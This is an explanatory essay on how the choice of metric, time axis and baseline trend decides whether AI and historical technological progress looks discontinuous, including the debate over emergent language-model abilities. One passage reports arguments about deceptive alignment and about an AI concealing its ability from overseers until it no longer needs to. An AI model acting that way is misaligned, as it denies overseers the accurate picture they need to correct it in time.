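# How the choice of metric and time axis decides whether AI progress looks discontinuous

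## Smoothness, speed and the choices behind a progress chart

Researchers who track AI progress usually plot some measure of ability against time and fit a curve to the points. A *discontinuity* is a single result that lies well above the curve expected from earlier results. People disagree about whether AI has produced discontinuities and whether it will, partly because the same models can look like steady progress on one chart and a sudden leap on another.

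A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 1,024 after ten years. A linear scale gives every unit the same height, so the first five years, in which the quantity grows from 1 to 32, fill only the bottom 3% of the chart, while the last year alone fills half of it. The curve looks flat for years and then very steep. A logarithmic scale gives every doubling the same height, so the same ten years form a straight line.

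| Year | Value | Height on a linear scale | Height on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% | 0% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.4% | 20% |
| 4 | 16 | 1.6% | 40% |
| 6 | 64 | 6.3% | 60% |
| 8 | 256 | 25% | 80% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 100% | 100% |

On a linear scale, exponential growth seems to shoot up near the right-hand edge whether the chart ends at year seven, ten or twenty. A linear scale shows differences and a logarithmic scale shows ratios. Both are correct, but a reader has to know whether differences or ratios matter for the question.

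Real AI data behave the same way. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes 50% of the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the metric, found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, has one of 719 minutes. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (Lewis, 2026) points out that on a linear scale, this one update is a greater advance than all AI progress up to and including Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, it is about 1.3 doublings. Lewis also compares time horizons with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that the research group Epoch AI estimates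 from many tests. Lewis finds that the two charts are essentially the same with the vertical axis transformed, even though time horizons curve steeply upwards and the ECI climbs in a shallow, nearly straight line.

### Jump, acceleration and speed

Someone who calls AI progress "sudden" may be making any of three claims. The doubling series can illustrate each one on a logarithmic scale, where the series normally forms a straight line.

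A *jump* is one result above the trend. Suppose the quantity reaches 64 in year six, on schedule, and then 256 in year seven instead of 128. If it then goes back to doubling every year, the line keeps its old slope but sits one doubling higher, so the quantity stays one year ahead of the old trend.

An *acceleration* is a lasting rise in the slope. Here too the quantity reaches 256 in year seven, but it keeps quadrupling, to 1,024 in year eight and 4,096 in year nine. Its lead over the old trend grows from one year to two to three. In year seven, nobody can tell a jump from an acceleration, because a single high point fits both.

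*Speed* is how much changes per year. A quantity that doubles every month from the outset multiplies by 4,096 each year, but its logarithmic chart has no jump or bend.

Even these distinctions depend on the scale. On a linear chart the plain doubling series gets steeper every year, so an analyst who works with the raw numbers will report an acceleration, while one who works with logarithms will not. A jump and an acceleration can also occur together. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, with earlier models, and found both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep.

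People most often overlook the case where progress is fast but never jumps. Scott Alexander (2023), in *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, compares it to Mount Everest, where every point is about as high as the point a millimetre away, yet the face is too steep to ski down safely. *Modelling Continuous Progress* separates speed from abruptness in a toy model of AI that improves itself. One setting controls how abruptly self-improvement begins, and an independent one controls how powerful it is after that. Most of the model's "continuous" runs still rise steeply. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* argues for the same distinction. If AI speeds up AI research, each step comes only a little faster than the last, so progress is strictly continuous. But if the growth rate rises far enough and soon enough, people living through it could hardly tell it from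 a discontinuity.

### Why continuity settles little

Much of the literature asks whether AI progress will be "continuous". In mathematics, a function is continuous if a small enough step along the horizontal axis always produces a small step on the vertical one. This definition doesn't help in judging AI progress, because companies release models one at a time and the best score moves in steps. On Epoch AI's index, the best score stood at 150.3 after OpenAI released GPT-5 Pro on 7 October 2025, and stayed there until Google's Gemini 3 Pro raised it to 153.1 on 18 November. Strictly speaking, every new record is therefore a discontinuity. But one can also draw a continuous curve through any finite set of points, however far apart they are, so the same scores can be made to look continuous.

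*Continuous takeoff is a bad name* examines the best-known dispute on the subject, between the alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano, whose view is usually called "continuous", expects progress in small, frequent steps. Yudkowsky expects larger, rarer steps, as researchers hit on insights that are hard to foresee. Both expect progress in steps, so neither view is strictly continuous. Continuity also doesn't determine how easy a curve is to predict. An S-shaped curve is continuous, but its ceiling is very hard to guess from its lower half. The rounding function is discontinuous, but its steps are so regular that anyone can extend it after seeing a few. The post concludes that the real disagreement is about how closely future progress will resemble past progress, and that this matters because it affects whether people will know when dangerous capabilities are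 near and be able to respond in time.

Those questions are pressing in the study of *deceptive alignment*, also called scheming, in which a model behaves as its overseers want during training in order to pursue other goals later. In some arguments, scheming appears at a sharp gain in capability, too quickly for overseers to respond. *Continuity Assumptions* holds that continuous progress would help, because overseers could see critical measurements steepen and then slow down or halt, whereas at a true jump they would usually be too late. But even a continuous curve may leave too little time to act if it steepens over two days rather than two years. Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) also relays Yudkowsky's point that an AI could conceal its ability until it no longer needed to. Overseers would then see a flat line followed by a jump, even if the real ability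 had grown smoothly.

### Four choices

Asking whether the future will resemble the past is better than asking whether progress is continuous, but it leaves open which record of the past to use. Analysts have to choose a metric, a horizontal axis, a baseline trend, and which models and dates to include before they can report a jump, an acceleration or a high speed.

The *metric* is the quantity on the vertical axis. Most metrics come from *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, typically the share of tasks that a model completes. Vaintrob's *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* uses the example of FrontierMath, a benchmark of 300 hard mathematics problems. A model that solves 60 more problems than its predecessor gains 20 percentage points, whether it has become far better at mathematics or has picked up one missing skill that 60 similar problems all required. The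 benchmark's designers also decide how many problems to include at each level of difficulty, so ten points near the bottom of the scale may not represent the same progress as ten points near the top.

*Pretraining loss* involves no such list of tasks. Companies first train a language model on a very large body of text, and loss measures how badly this base model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, as a metric for comparing developers. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found in OpenAI's figures that loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025. But loss covers only part of what makes a model capable. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the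 frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn, among other things, to write code and solve science problems. Lewis compares loss to human reaction time, which has proper units and correlates weakly with intelligence, although a person who reacts twice as fast is not considered twice as clever.

The relative size of the steps between OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5 depends heavily on the metric. Many people felt that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was smaller than the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. On an early version of Epoch AI's index, it was possibly twice as large, and Lewis estimates that it was about 30 times as large in minutes of time horizon. Lewis doubts that any of these numbers measures "true" capability, because we have no scale on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement. That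 seems right, so any chart of general ability can show the order of the models fairly reliably, but the size of the gaps between them much less reliably.

A poor metric can also make steady growth look abrupt. Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year, while researchers can measure it only vaguely. Someone publishes a minor paper about benchmark gains in the year it goes from 5 to 15, and society is transformed in the year it goes from 66 to 200. Researchers find the right metric only afterwards, and then see that the rate never changed.

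The horizontal axis is most often calendar time, but many charts instead use *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. These numbers are so large that researchers count them in *orders of magnitude*, or factors of ten: a training run of 10^26 operations is one order of magnitude larger than a run of 10^25. Suppose a score rises by 5 points with every tenfold increase in compute. The score then forms a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of compute. It rises 5 points a year if companies increase their compute tenfold every year, and 60 points a year if they do so every month, but the line on the compute chart is the same in both cases. Such a chart can show that progress is predictable but not how long anyone has to prepare. The same is true of charts that use *effective compute*, which also counts the efficiency gained from better algorithms.

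Some charts space models evenly by release instead of by date. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 155.07, 156.22 and 158.55 on Epoch AI's index, so the second gain was about twice the first. Plotting the same scores by date raises the apparent speed-up from twofold to fourfold, because the second gain took 28 days and the first took 56. The uncertainty ranges around the scores overlap, so they aren't good evidence of a real speed-up on either axis.

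The *baseline trend* is the curve that an analyst fits to earlier data and extends forward. Suppose the analyst has the doubling series only up to year five, when it stands at 32, and extends the latest yearly gain of 16 in a straight line. The forecast for year ten is 112, so the actual value of 1,024 looks like an enormous jump. The straight line would not have reached that value until year 67. An analyst who extended the doublings would have forecast exactly 1,024 and seen no jump.

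The data can guide this choice to some extent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an exponential curve fitted models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line, and better than a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a finite date. With short or noisy records, several curves may fit about equally well. AI Impacts, which measures the size of a discontinuity in years of past progress, says it uses judgment to decide how to extrapolate.

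The choice of *models and dates* also affects how smooth progress looks. Removing every second point from the doubling series makes each remaining step a quadrupling. Such gaps are common because testing takes staff and time. METR warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models, and names GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among those without a figure. It also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so its figures are least exact for the most capable models.

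How often companies release models also affects how fast progress looks. Lewis imagines a company that has one very strong model and can either release it directly or release a hundred small upgrades leading up to it. Both routes reach the same ability on the same day, but a chart that counts each new top-ranked model would show one step in the first case and an unprecedented burst in the second. To keep more frequent releases from looking like faster progress, Epoch AI repeated its analysis with daily values interpolated between record-setting models.

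The starting date can change a forecast more than any of this. Over the whole period since 2019, time horizons have doubled every seven months, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's later update, puts the doubling time for more recent models at about three and a half months, which is roughly tenfold growth a year. Over two years, the longer trend implies about 11-fold growth and the recent one about 100-fold.

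## Past technologies measured in years ahead of trend

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) searched the history of technology for abrupt jumps. The group studies the future of AI and wanted to know how often other technologies had jumped so that it could judge how likely AI is to do so. Pyramids, steamships and superconductors are not measured in the same unit, so the researchers measured each jump by the number of years of progress at the previous rate that it equalled.

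### How the researchers chose cases and baselines

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes the procedure as of December 2019. The researchers collected about ninety suggestions of abrupt technological change. They asked for examples on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty, and searched Google Images for steep-looking graphs. They did not finish examining about fifty of the suggestions, mostly because they lacked time or data.

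For each case, the researchers looked for a metric with a historical record, which left them many to choose from. For the cotton gin, which removes seeds from cotton, they list eight ways to measure progress, including cotton ginned per worker per day, the cost of producing a dollar's worth of ginned cotton, and the number of injured workers. A machine that greatly changes one of these may barely change another. The researchers favoured metrics that seemed likely to contain a jump and had data that was easy to find. They avoided metrics that could be contrived to contain one, such as weekly seltzer deliveries to a researcher's street around the time the household discovered a cheap shop.

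They then decided what trend the points before each data point had formed. They required at least two earlier points and assumed a straight line or an exponential curve unless the data very clearly followed something else. In ambiguous cases they leaned towards the exponential. They also chose where the trend began. For example, if a metric stayed flat from 1900 to 1967 and then climbed, they might judge a result from 1992 against a straight line starting in 1967. They calculated the slope as the average progress between the first and last points of the chosen stretch, rather than using a line of best fit. They kept the old trend after one surprising result but started a new, faster one after two in a row.

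AI Impacts calls a result a *substantial* discontinuity if it is at least ten years ahead of this baseline. Substantial discontinuities are *large* if they are at least a hundred years ahead, and *moderate* otherwise. A researcher also judged whether each result clearly broke with an established trend, and if so labelled it *robust*. This label matters because a result can be a century ahead of a best guess and still be unsurprising, if the earlier data were too sparse or noisy to make the guess reliable.

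### The formula

Let f be the baseline trend. If a new result reaches level y at time t, and the baseline would have reached y at time t*, the result is

t* − t years ahead of trend.

If the trend is linear, the number of years ahead of trend is the gap between the observed value y and the trend's value f(t), divided by the slope. If the trend is exponential, it is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings between f(t) and y.

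AI Impacts gives the example of a metric that stood at 600 units five years ago, had been rising by two units a year, and now reaches 800. At the old rate it would now be at 610, so it is 190 units, or 95 years, ahead of trend. Because the calculation allows for elapsed time, a metric that stalls for a century and then makes up all the expected progress at once counts as zero years ahead.

The shape of the baseline can matter more than the new result. Suppose a technology scores 1, 2, 4 and 8 on some metric in years 0 to 3, and then 32 in year 4.

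| Baseline | Formula | Year in which it reaches 32 | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 2^t | 5 | 1 |
| Line continuing the latest yearly gain | 8 + 4(t − 3) | 9 | 5 |
| Line through the first and last points | 1 + 7t/3 | 13.3 | 9.3 |

The exponential fits these data better because it passes through all four early points. A straight line through the first and last points gives 3.3 and 5.7 in the years when the scores were 2 and 4.

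The scale of the metric doesn't affect the number of years ahead of trend if the analyst rescales the baseline along with the data. Suppose the analyst squares all the scores, for example by measuring ships by deck area instead of length. The scores become 1, 4, 16, 64 and 1,024, and the exponential baseline becomes 4^t, which reaches 1,024 in year 5, so the result is still one year ahead. The squared version of the long straight line still reaches the new level in year 13.3. The same holds for any rescaling g that keeps the scores in order, because the rescaled baseline g(f(t)) equals the rescaled score g(y) exactly when f(t) equals y.

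The answer changes if the analyst rescales the scores and then fits a new curve, because the new curve is a different forecast. A straight line through the first and last squared scores rises by 21 a year and reaches 1,024 only in year 48.7, so the same result is 44.7 years ahead of the trend. If the analyst instead takes logarithms before drawing the line, the result is one year ahead.

In Sempere's *Discontinuous Progress in Technological Trends*, the number of years by which a record for travelling around the Earth beat the trend depends on how the trend is fitted. The switch from ships and trains to aircraft, which Sempere dates to 1931, was 11 years ahead of a straight line fitted to travel times and 40.5 years ahead of one fitted to their logarithms. Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961, the first human spaceflight, was one year ahead of the first line and 27.5 years ahead of the second. Sempere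 points out that the line fitted to travel times would have predicted negative times before long.

### What the search found

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) summarises the results for 37 trends, although the project's main page counts 38. Ten events produced large robust discontinuities and another five produced moderate robust ones. A further 48 events departed from the best-guess trend by at least ten years, and often by a hundred, but the earlier trends were too unclear to make this remarkable. The table lists the ten large robust discontinuities with the sizes that AI Impacts reports.

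| Event | Year | Metric | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of tallest structure | more than 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
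| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of travel across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | more than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive energy per weight | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| YBa2Cu3O7 superconductor | 1987 | Warmest superconducting temperature | 140 |

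About a third of the trends contained at least one large robust discontinuity, and on average these jumps made up 14% of a trend's total progress. Grace concluded that discontinuities are more common than expected, though still not that common. A technology's fame was a poor predictor of whether it produced one. For example, book production rose above trend with the printing press, but by hardly more than it had in other centuries around that time. The press had a clearer effect on the growth rate, which was faster afterwards.

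A result far above trend has often been the start of faster progress. By Grace's quick count, 15 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them the change coincided with a discontinuity, though Grace cautions that someone should check the count before relying on it. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before YBa2Cu3O7 and by 5.7 kelvin a year afterwards.

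### The same invention on different charts

Land speed records have one obvious metric, so the only dispute is over the baseline. In AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records*, no vehicle is more than ten years ahead of a single straight line fitted to all the records. When the researchers divided the same records into several straight stretches, four jet-powered vehicles were 12, 13, 25 and 13 years ahead. The single line averages slow decades with fast ones, while the shorter lines reflect the slow stretch just before jets took over, when the record rose by 1.8 mph a year. It then rose by 164 mph a year until 1965. Grace regards this change of pace as more basic than any of the jumps. It is also easier to see, though measuring it still requires choosing where the fast stretch begins and ends.

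The baseline for Atlantic crossing speed changed from ships to planes once planes began making the crossing. The fastest liner of 1909 averaged about 26 knots, and in 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across in a bomber at 106 knots. Liners had been gaining roughly 0.22 knots a year, so the extra 80 knots equaled about 360 years of progress. Subtracting the years since 1909 gives the 351 years ahead of trend that AI Impacts reports. Concorde crossed at 1,035 knots in 1973, nearly ten times as fast as the bomber, but was only 19 years ahead of trend because it was compared with earlier planes, which had been improving much faster than ships.

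Aircraft had been getting faster gradually before one first crossed the Atlantic in 1919. The Wright brothers' 1903 plane could fly at about 30 mph, a speed ocean liners did not average until 1909. Grace calculates that if the plane could have crossed the ocean, it would have been about six years ahead of trend, below the ten-year threshold. But no plane could fly the roughly 1,600 miles required until 1919, and the transatlantic speed record then reflected sixteen years of gains at once. For airspeed itself, AI Impacts found only one discontinuity of more than ten years between 1903 and 1976, in 1956.

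The ballistic missile is a similar case. To coast across the Atlantic, a missile must travel at around 7,000 knots, far faster than any plane of the 1950s. The first missile with enough range was therefore certain to break the speed record by a wide margin, and Grace thinks that anyone following the steady rise in rocket speeds could have predicted it. The jump applied only to military payloads, because passengers still travelled by plane.

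Whether a communication technology looks discontinuous can depend on the length of the message being measured. The transatlantic telegraph of 1858 was 2,085 years ahead of trend for a 140-character message, but it took 16 hours to send 98 words. Grace estimates that a ship would still have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words.

Penicillin was a celebrated breakthrough, but AI Impacts' *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* (2020) found no jump on any of the four metrics it examined. US deaths from syphilis fell steeply in the 1940s, but the largest departure from trend was only five years. It came in about 1940, and as late as June 1942 there was only enough American-made penicillin for ten patients. Reported cases fell by around 80% over fifteen years, with no single year more than four years ahead of trend, although the data start in 1941, so there is almost no earlier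 trend to compare with. Cure rates did not clearly improve, as the older treatment with arsenic and bismuth reportedly cured more than 90% of the patients who completed it.

Perhaps only a quarter of syphilis patients finished the treatment used before penicillin, which was toxic and took about a year. Penicillin took about eight days, and nearly everyone could finish it. If penicillin caused a jump, it was probably in the total burden of treatment, for which nobody has a numerical series. Treatment was already improving quickly by that measure. Salvarsan, the arsenic drug introduced in 1910, had replaced mercury, which killed many patients and may not have worked. AI Impacts tentatively guesses that penicillin was huge progress but not a large discontinuity. The group did not look into cure rates or treatment costs thoroughly, so this is weaker evidence than the record on deaths.

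Whether nuclear weapons look discontinuous depends on the metric, and changing the baseline hardly matters. Over about 1,100 years, the best explosives went from half the energy of TNT per unit of weight to roughly twice its energy, which is two doublings. The first bombs had about 4,500 times the energy of TNT per unit of weight, or eleven more doublings. At that rate, these rounded figures place the bombs over 6,000 years ahead of trend, and AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* gives about 7,000. With a linear baseline, or an exponential one that leaves out early gunpowder, the bombs are still over 3,000 years ahead.

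Yet nuclear weapons were not clearly cheaper than conventional explosives for the same energy. AI Impacts estimates that a ton of TNT cost about $10,500 in 1920, in 2014 dollars. The same energy from an early nuclear weapon cost about $16,800 counting only the expense of making one more bomb, or $111,000 with the cost of the Manhattan Project spread over the nine bombs built by 1946. The comparison is rough because the conventional figure covers only the explosive material. AI Impacts also had too little earlier price data to calculate years ahead of trend for cost.

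In *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, Grace (2015) guessed from this case that people search hard for improvements in whatever they care about most, so progress on that measure will be smooth if many small improvements are available. The later data fit this fairly well. Grace found an average of 4.6 discontinuities per trend for product features such as the size of a ship, which are good to have but aren't the point of the product, and 0.7 for all other metrics. However, only three trends came close to measuring overall value, and their data were poor enough that a jump could have gone unnoticed. Nuclear weapons may not be a clean example either, because the cost of delivering an explosion may have fallen abruptly. One plane could carry the bomb, while an equivalent load of TNT needed many planes and crews.

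### What a year of past progress is worth

AI Impacts says it picked cases because they looked discontinuous, so it treats its frequencies as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. Its stated aim was to learn how easy large jumps are to find and where they tend to occur. The frequencies could also be too low, because AI Impacts studied some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps outside those years. Grace expects many small errors in the data, but would be surprised if corrections added or removed more than three of the robust events.

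A flat baseline is a more serious problem, because the formula divides by the slope. When past progress is close to zero, even a small improvement counts as thousands of years ahead of trend. The Pyramid of Djoser was nearly five times as tall as the previous record, and the first intercontinental missile was about 35 times as fast. The pyramid is further ahead in years because builders had taken 7,000 years to get from five metres to thirteen. The Eiffel Tower was about 10,000 years ahead on the list of the tallest structures ever built, but 54 years ahead on the list of the tallest structures standing at the time. Tall spires had collapsed over the centuries, which lowered the second record and let later builders raise it again.

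The "robust" label is the main safeguard against such results. Grace counts the Eiffel Tower only as a moderate robust discontinuity, and the label also excludes Columbus's second voyage. That crossing was 1,465 years ahead of the trend in speed, which AI Impacts attributes to chance, a more experienced crew, and Columbus now knowing where the ships were going. Excluding these cases is sensible, but it depends on a researcher's judgment instead of the measured number of years.

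An unusually shaped trend can also reduce the number of years a technology appears to be ahead. Royal Navy warships grew roughly along a hyperbola that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. If all ships followed that curve, Grace notes, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years ahead instead of 400. It could not have been much further ahead, however large it was, because the curve would have passed every possible size by the end of the 1860s. Actual ships did not grow that way, and nobody built one larger than the *Great Eastern* for forty years.

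The number of years a technology was ahead of trend does not measure its importance. The *Great Eastern* and the Paris Gun both rank above penicillin on this measure. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it never filled its holds and lost money for years until its owners sold it to lay telegraph cable. The Paris Gun could shell a city from 75 miles away but did little military damage.

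### From old machines to AI

In a 2018 assessment, updated in May 2020, AI Impacts said it knew of no compelling argument that a large discontinuity in AI was more likely than the "extremely low base rate for all technologies". It called the question open and noted that many people disagree.

The base rate of discontinuities depends on whether one counts per year, per data point or per trend. Across the trends that AI Impacts studied, large robust discontinuities occurred at an average rate of 0.1% per year. They made up 1.4% of new data points, and 32% of trends had at least one. For a metric that gets one new record a decade, the yearly and per-record rates nearly agree. But for an AI metric with ten new records a year, a 1.4% chance per record adds up to 13% a year, which is over a hundred times the yearly rate. We can't tell from old trends with long gaps between records which rate applies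 to a field that moves this quickly. All three figures are also probably too high for an ordinary technology because of how the researchers chose their cases.

The investigation included only two AI trends, which Grace concedes isn't many. The best chess programs improved so evenly from 1984 to 2018 that a result four years ahead of trend in 2008 stands out. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, was a few years ahead of a trend based on only two earlier years of results. Neither reached the ten-year threshold, which is demanding in a fast-growing field. With time horizons doubling every seven months, a model ten years ahead of trend would complete tasks about 145,000 times as long as expected. AI Impacts' method would not count a model one year ahead of trend as a discontinuity.

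## Language-model abilities that jump on one score and not on another

Researchers can score the same set of language-model answers in two ways and find a sudden jump on one score and steady progress on the other. Nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead of trend in energy per unit of weight but not clearly cheaper than TNT. The language-model case is stranger because both scores come from the same answers, whereas weight and cost are different properties of a bomb.

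### Abilities missing from small models

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On their charts, the score stays near random guessing over a wide range of model sizes and then rises well above it. The horizontal axis is training compute or the number of *parameters*, the numbers a model learns in training. They gathered these curves from earlier work, mostly on tests in which the model sees a few solved examples before the question. The table gives the scale at which some of the abilities appeared.

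| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Answering questions truthfully (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 |
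| Telling which sense a word has in a sentence (Word in Context) | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |

The last row shows that small models can be a poor guide to how larger ones will perform. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context when it saw one example, and its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. Google later enlarged PaLM, a model of the same general design, from 62 to 540 billion parameters, and its score rose well above chance without the redesign that GPT-3's developers had proposed.

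Wei and colleagues already suspected that scoring partly explained the jumps. An exact-match score gives no credit for a nearly right answer, so it can hide steady gains. On six of the emergent tasks they also measured the loss on the correct answers, and it improved even among small models whose scores were near chance. They thought scoring was at best an incomplete explanation, because some of the jumps occurred on classification tasks, which have no long answer to get exactly right, and because the loss did not show at what size the score would start to rise.

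### How all-or-nothing marking makes a jump

A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned this suspicion into a general explanation. A language model writes its answer in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose the loss per token falls smoothly as models grow, for example as (N/c)^α, where N is the number of parameters, c is a positive constant and α is negative. The probability p of getting a token right is then e^(−loss), which rises smoothly. If an answer has L tokens and errors are independent, the probability that every token is right is p^L. The expected number of wrong tokens is L(1 − p).

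| Probability that each token is right | Expected wrong tokens out of 50 | Exact match on 5 tokens | Exact match on 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 10 | 33% | 0.001% |
| 0.90 | 5 | 59% | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 2.5 | 77% | 8% |
| 0.98 | 1 | 90% | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 95% | 61% |

Raising p from 0.80 to 0.90 removes five mistakes per answer, but the 50-token score stays near zero. Raising p from 0.95 to 0.99 removes only two mistakes, yet the score rises from 8% to 61%. Errors are not really independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, but the formula reproduces the general shape of the published curves.

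The size of the apparent jump again depends on the baseline. Suppose the error rate per token halves every year, from 20% in year 0 to 10% and then 5%. An analyst who extends the halving and raises the per-token accuracy to the 50th power will correctly forecast the exact-match score of 8% in year 2. An analyst who draws a straight line through the first two exact-match scores won't expect 8% until year 15, so that score arrives 13 years ahead of trend. By AI Impacts' ten-year standard this would be a substantial discontinuity, even though the error rate kept halving every year.

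Having few test questions and few large models makes the effect sharper. At p = 0.90, a model has about a 60% chance of getting every question wrong on a 100-question test, so a model with a little ability can look like it has none. Developers also train few very large models, and the steep part of the curve may fall between two of them.

On multiple-choice tests, a question is usually scored 1 if the model gives the correct option the highest probability, and 0 otherwise. With two options, the score jumps from 0 to 1 when the probability of the correct one rises from 49% to 51%. The *Brier score*, which here is the squared gap between that probability and 1, only improves from 0.26 to 0.24.

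Schaeffer and colleagues tested the explanation by having four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When answers had four or five digits, accuracy jumped as model size increased, but the number of token edits needed to correct the same outputs fell smoothly. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model's accuracy was above chance.

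"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that had supplied many of the claimed cases. At most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed signs of emergence. Exact match and the multiple-choice grade accounted for over 92% of the cases in a hand-made list. Google's LaMDA models jumped on some tasks under the multiple-choice grade, but those jumps disappeared under the Brier score. With about 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 model families, a few jumps may also have appeared by chance.

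Finally, the researchers deliberately produced jumps in image models. As small networks that compress and rebuild pictures grew, their average error improved smoothly, but the share of pictures rebuilt to within a chosen error rose sharply at a certain size. This proves that a metric can create a jump, but not that metrics created the published ones. The GPT-3 and LaMDA results are better evidence of that, because there the researchers removed jumps that others had reported. They claim only that some reported emergent abilities are mirages, and say that language models might still have real ones.

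Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, object to the edit count as a replacement score. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724. The answer 2724 is only one edit from correct but is off by 7,000, so the edit count may be a poor measure of whether a model can add. They also point out that one of the smooth-looking charts has a logarithmic vertical axis, on which a rise from 10% to 100% is easy to overlook. On a few tasks, such as modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation, scores jumped even with partial credit. The translation case is weak because it relies on BLEU, which counts matching runs of words, and Schaeffer and colleagues show in simulations that BLEU is itself prone to sharp rises.

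Compounding errors may also explain a jump among more recent models. In *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage*, Son, Ko and Choi (2025) wrote questions about Korean dates and ages that take up to seven steps. Models trained with fewer than 2 × 10^25 operations scored almost zero, and scores rose sharply above that. But a straight line fitted to the weaker models predicted how well the five strongest would do at every intermediate step, and failed only at the last one. In one set of questions the last step is a simple division, which hardly needs a new ability. Son and colleagues hypothesize that errors compound across steps. A model that gets each of seven steps right 60% of the time would solve 3% of the problems, and at 90% it would solve 48%. With 50 questions in each set, they could not reliably tell a 1% success rate from zero.

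### Thresholds that survive a smoother score

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the dispute as Wei against Schaeffer. Later experiments don't fit neatly on either side.

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) changed the horizontal axis to pretraining loss. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mix of English and Chinese text and scored them on 12 test sets. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size. Scores improved from the start on eight test sets, but on the other four, models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2. Those four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam collection called C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of maths word problems.

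They then marked the two exam collections with continuous scores. The probability that models gave to the correct option also stayed flat until loss reached the threshold. The Brier score improved before that point, but to no better than 0.75, which a model can achieve by giving each of the four options a 25% probability without reading the question.

All-or-nothing marking therefore can't explain every threshold. But Du and colleagues found that scores start to climb gradually once loss falls below 2.2, rather than jumping. They did not repeat the check on the maths problems. MMLU scores also tend to rise when a model learns the multiple-choice format, so the exam thresholds may partly reflect familiarity with the format rather than subject knowledge. The 2.2 threshold doesn't apply to other developers' models, because loss depends on the training text and how it is split into tokens.

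Memorising facts provides a sharper example. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025), as described by Berti and colleagues, reports experiments that mixed invented biographies into a large body of web text. Below a critical share of biographies, a model learned almost none of them, even if each fact appeared thousands of times. Model size had a similar threshold. Both thresholds also appeared in the loss on text kept out of training, which is a continuous score.

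### Runs that succeed and runs that fail

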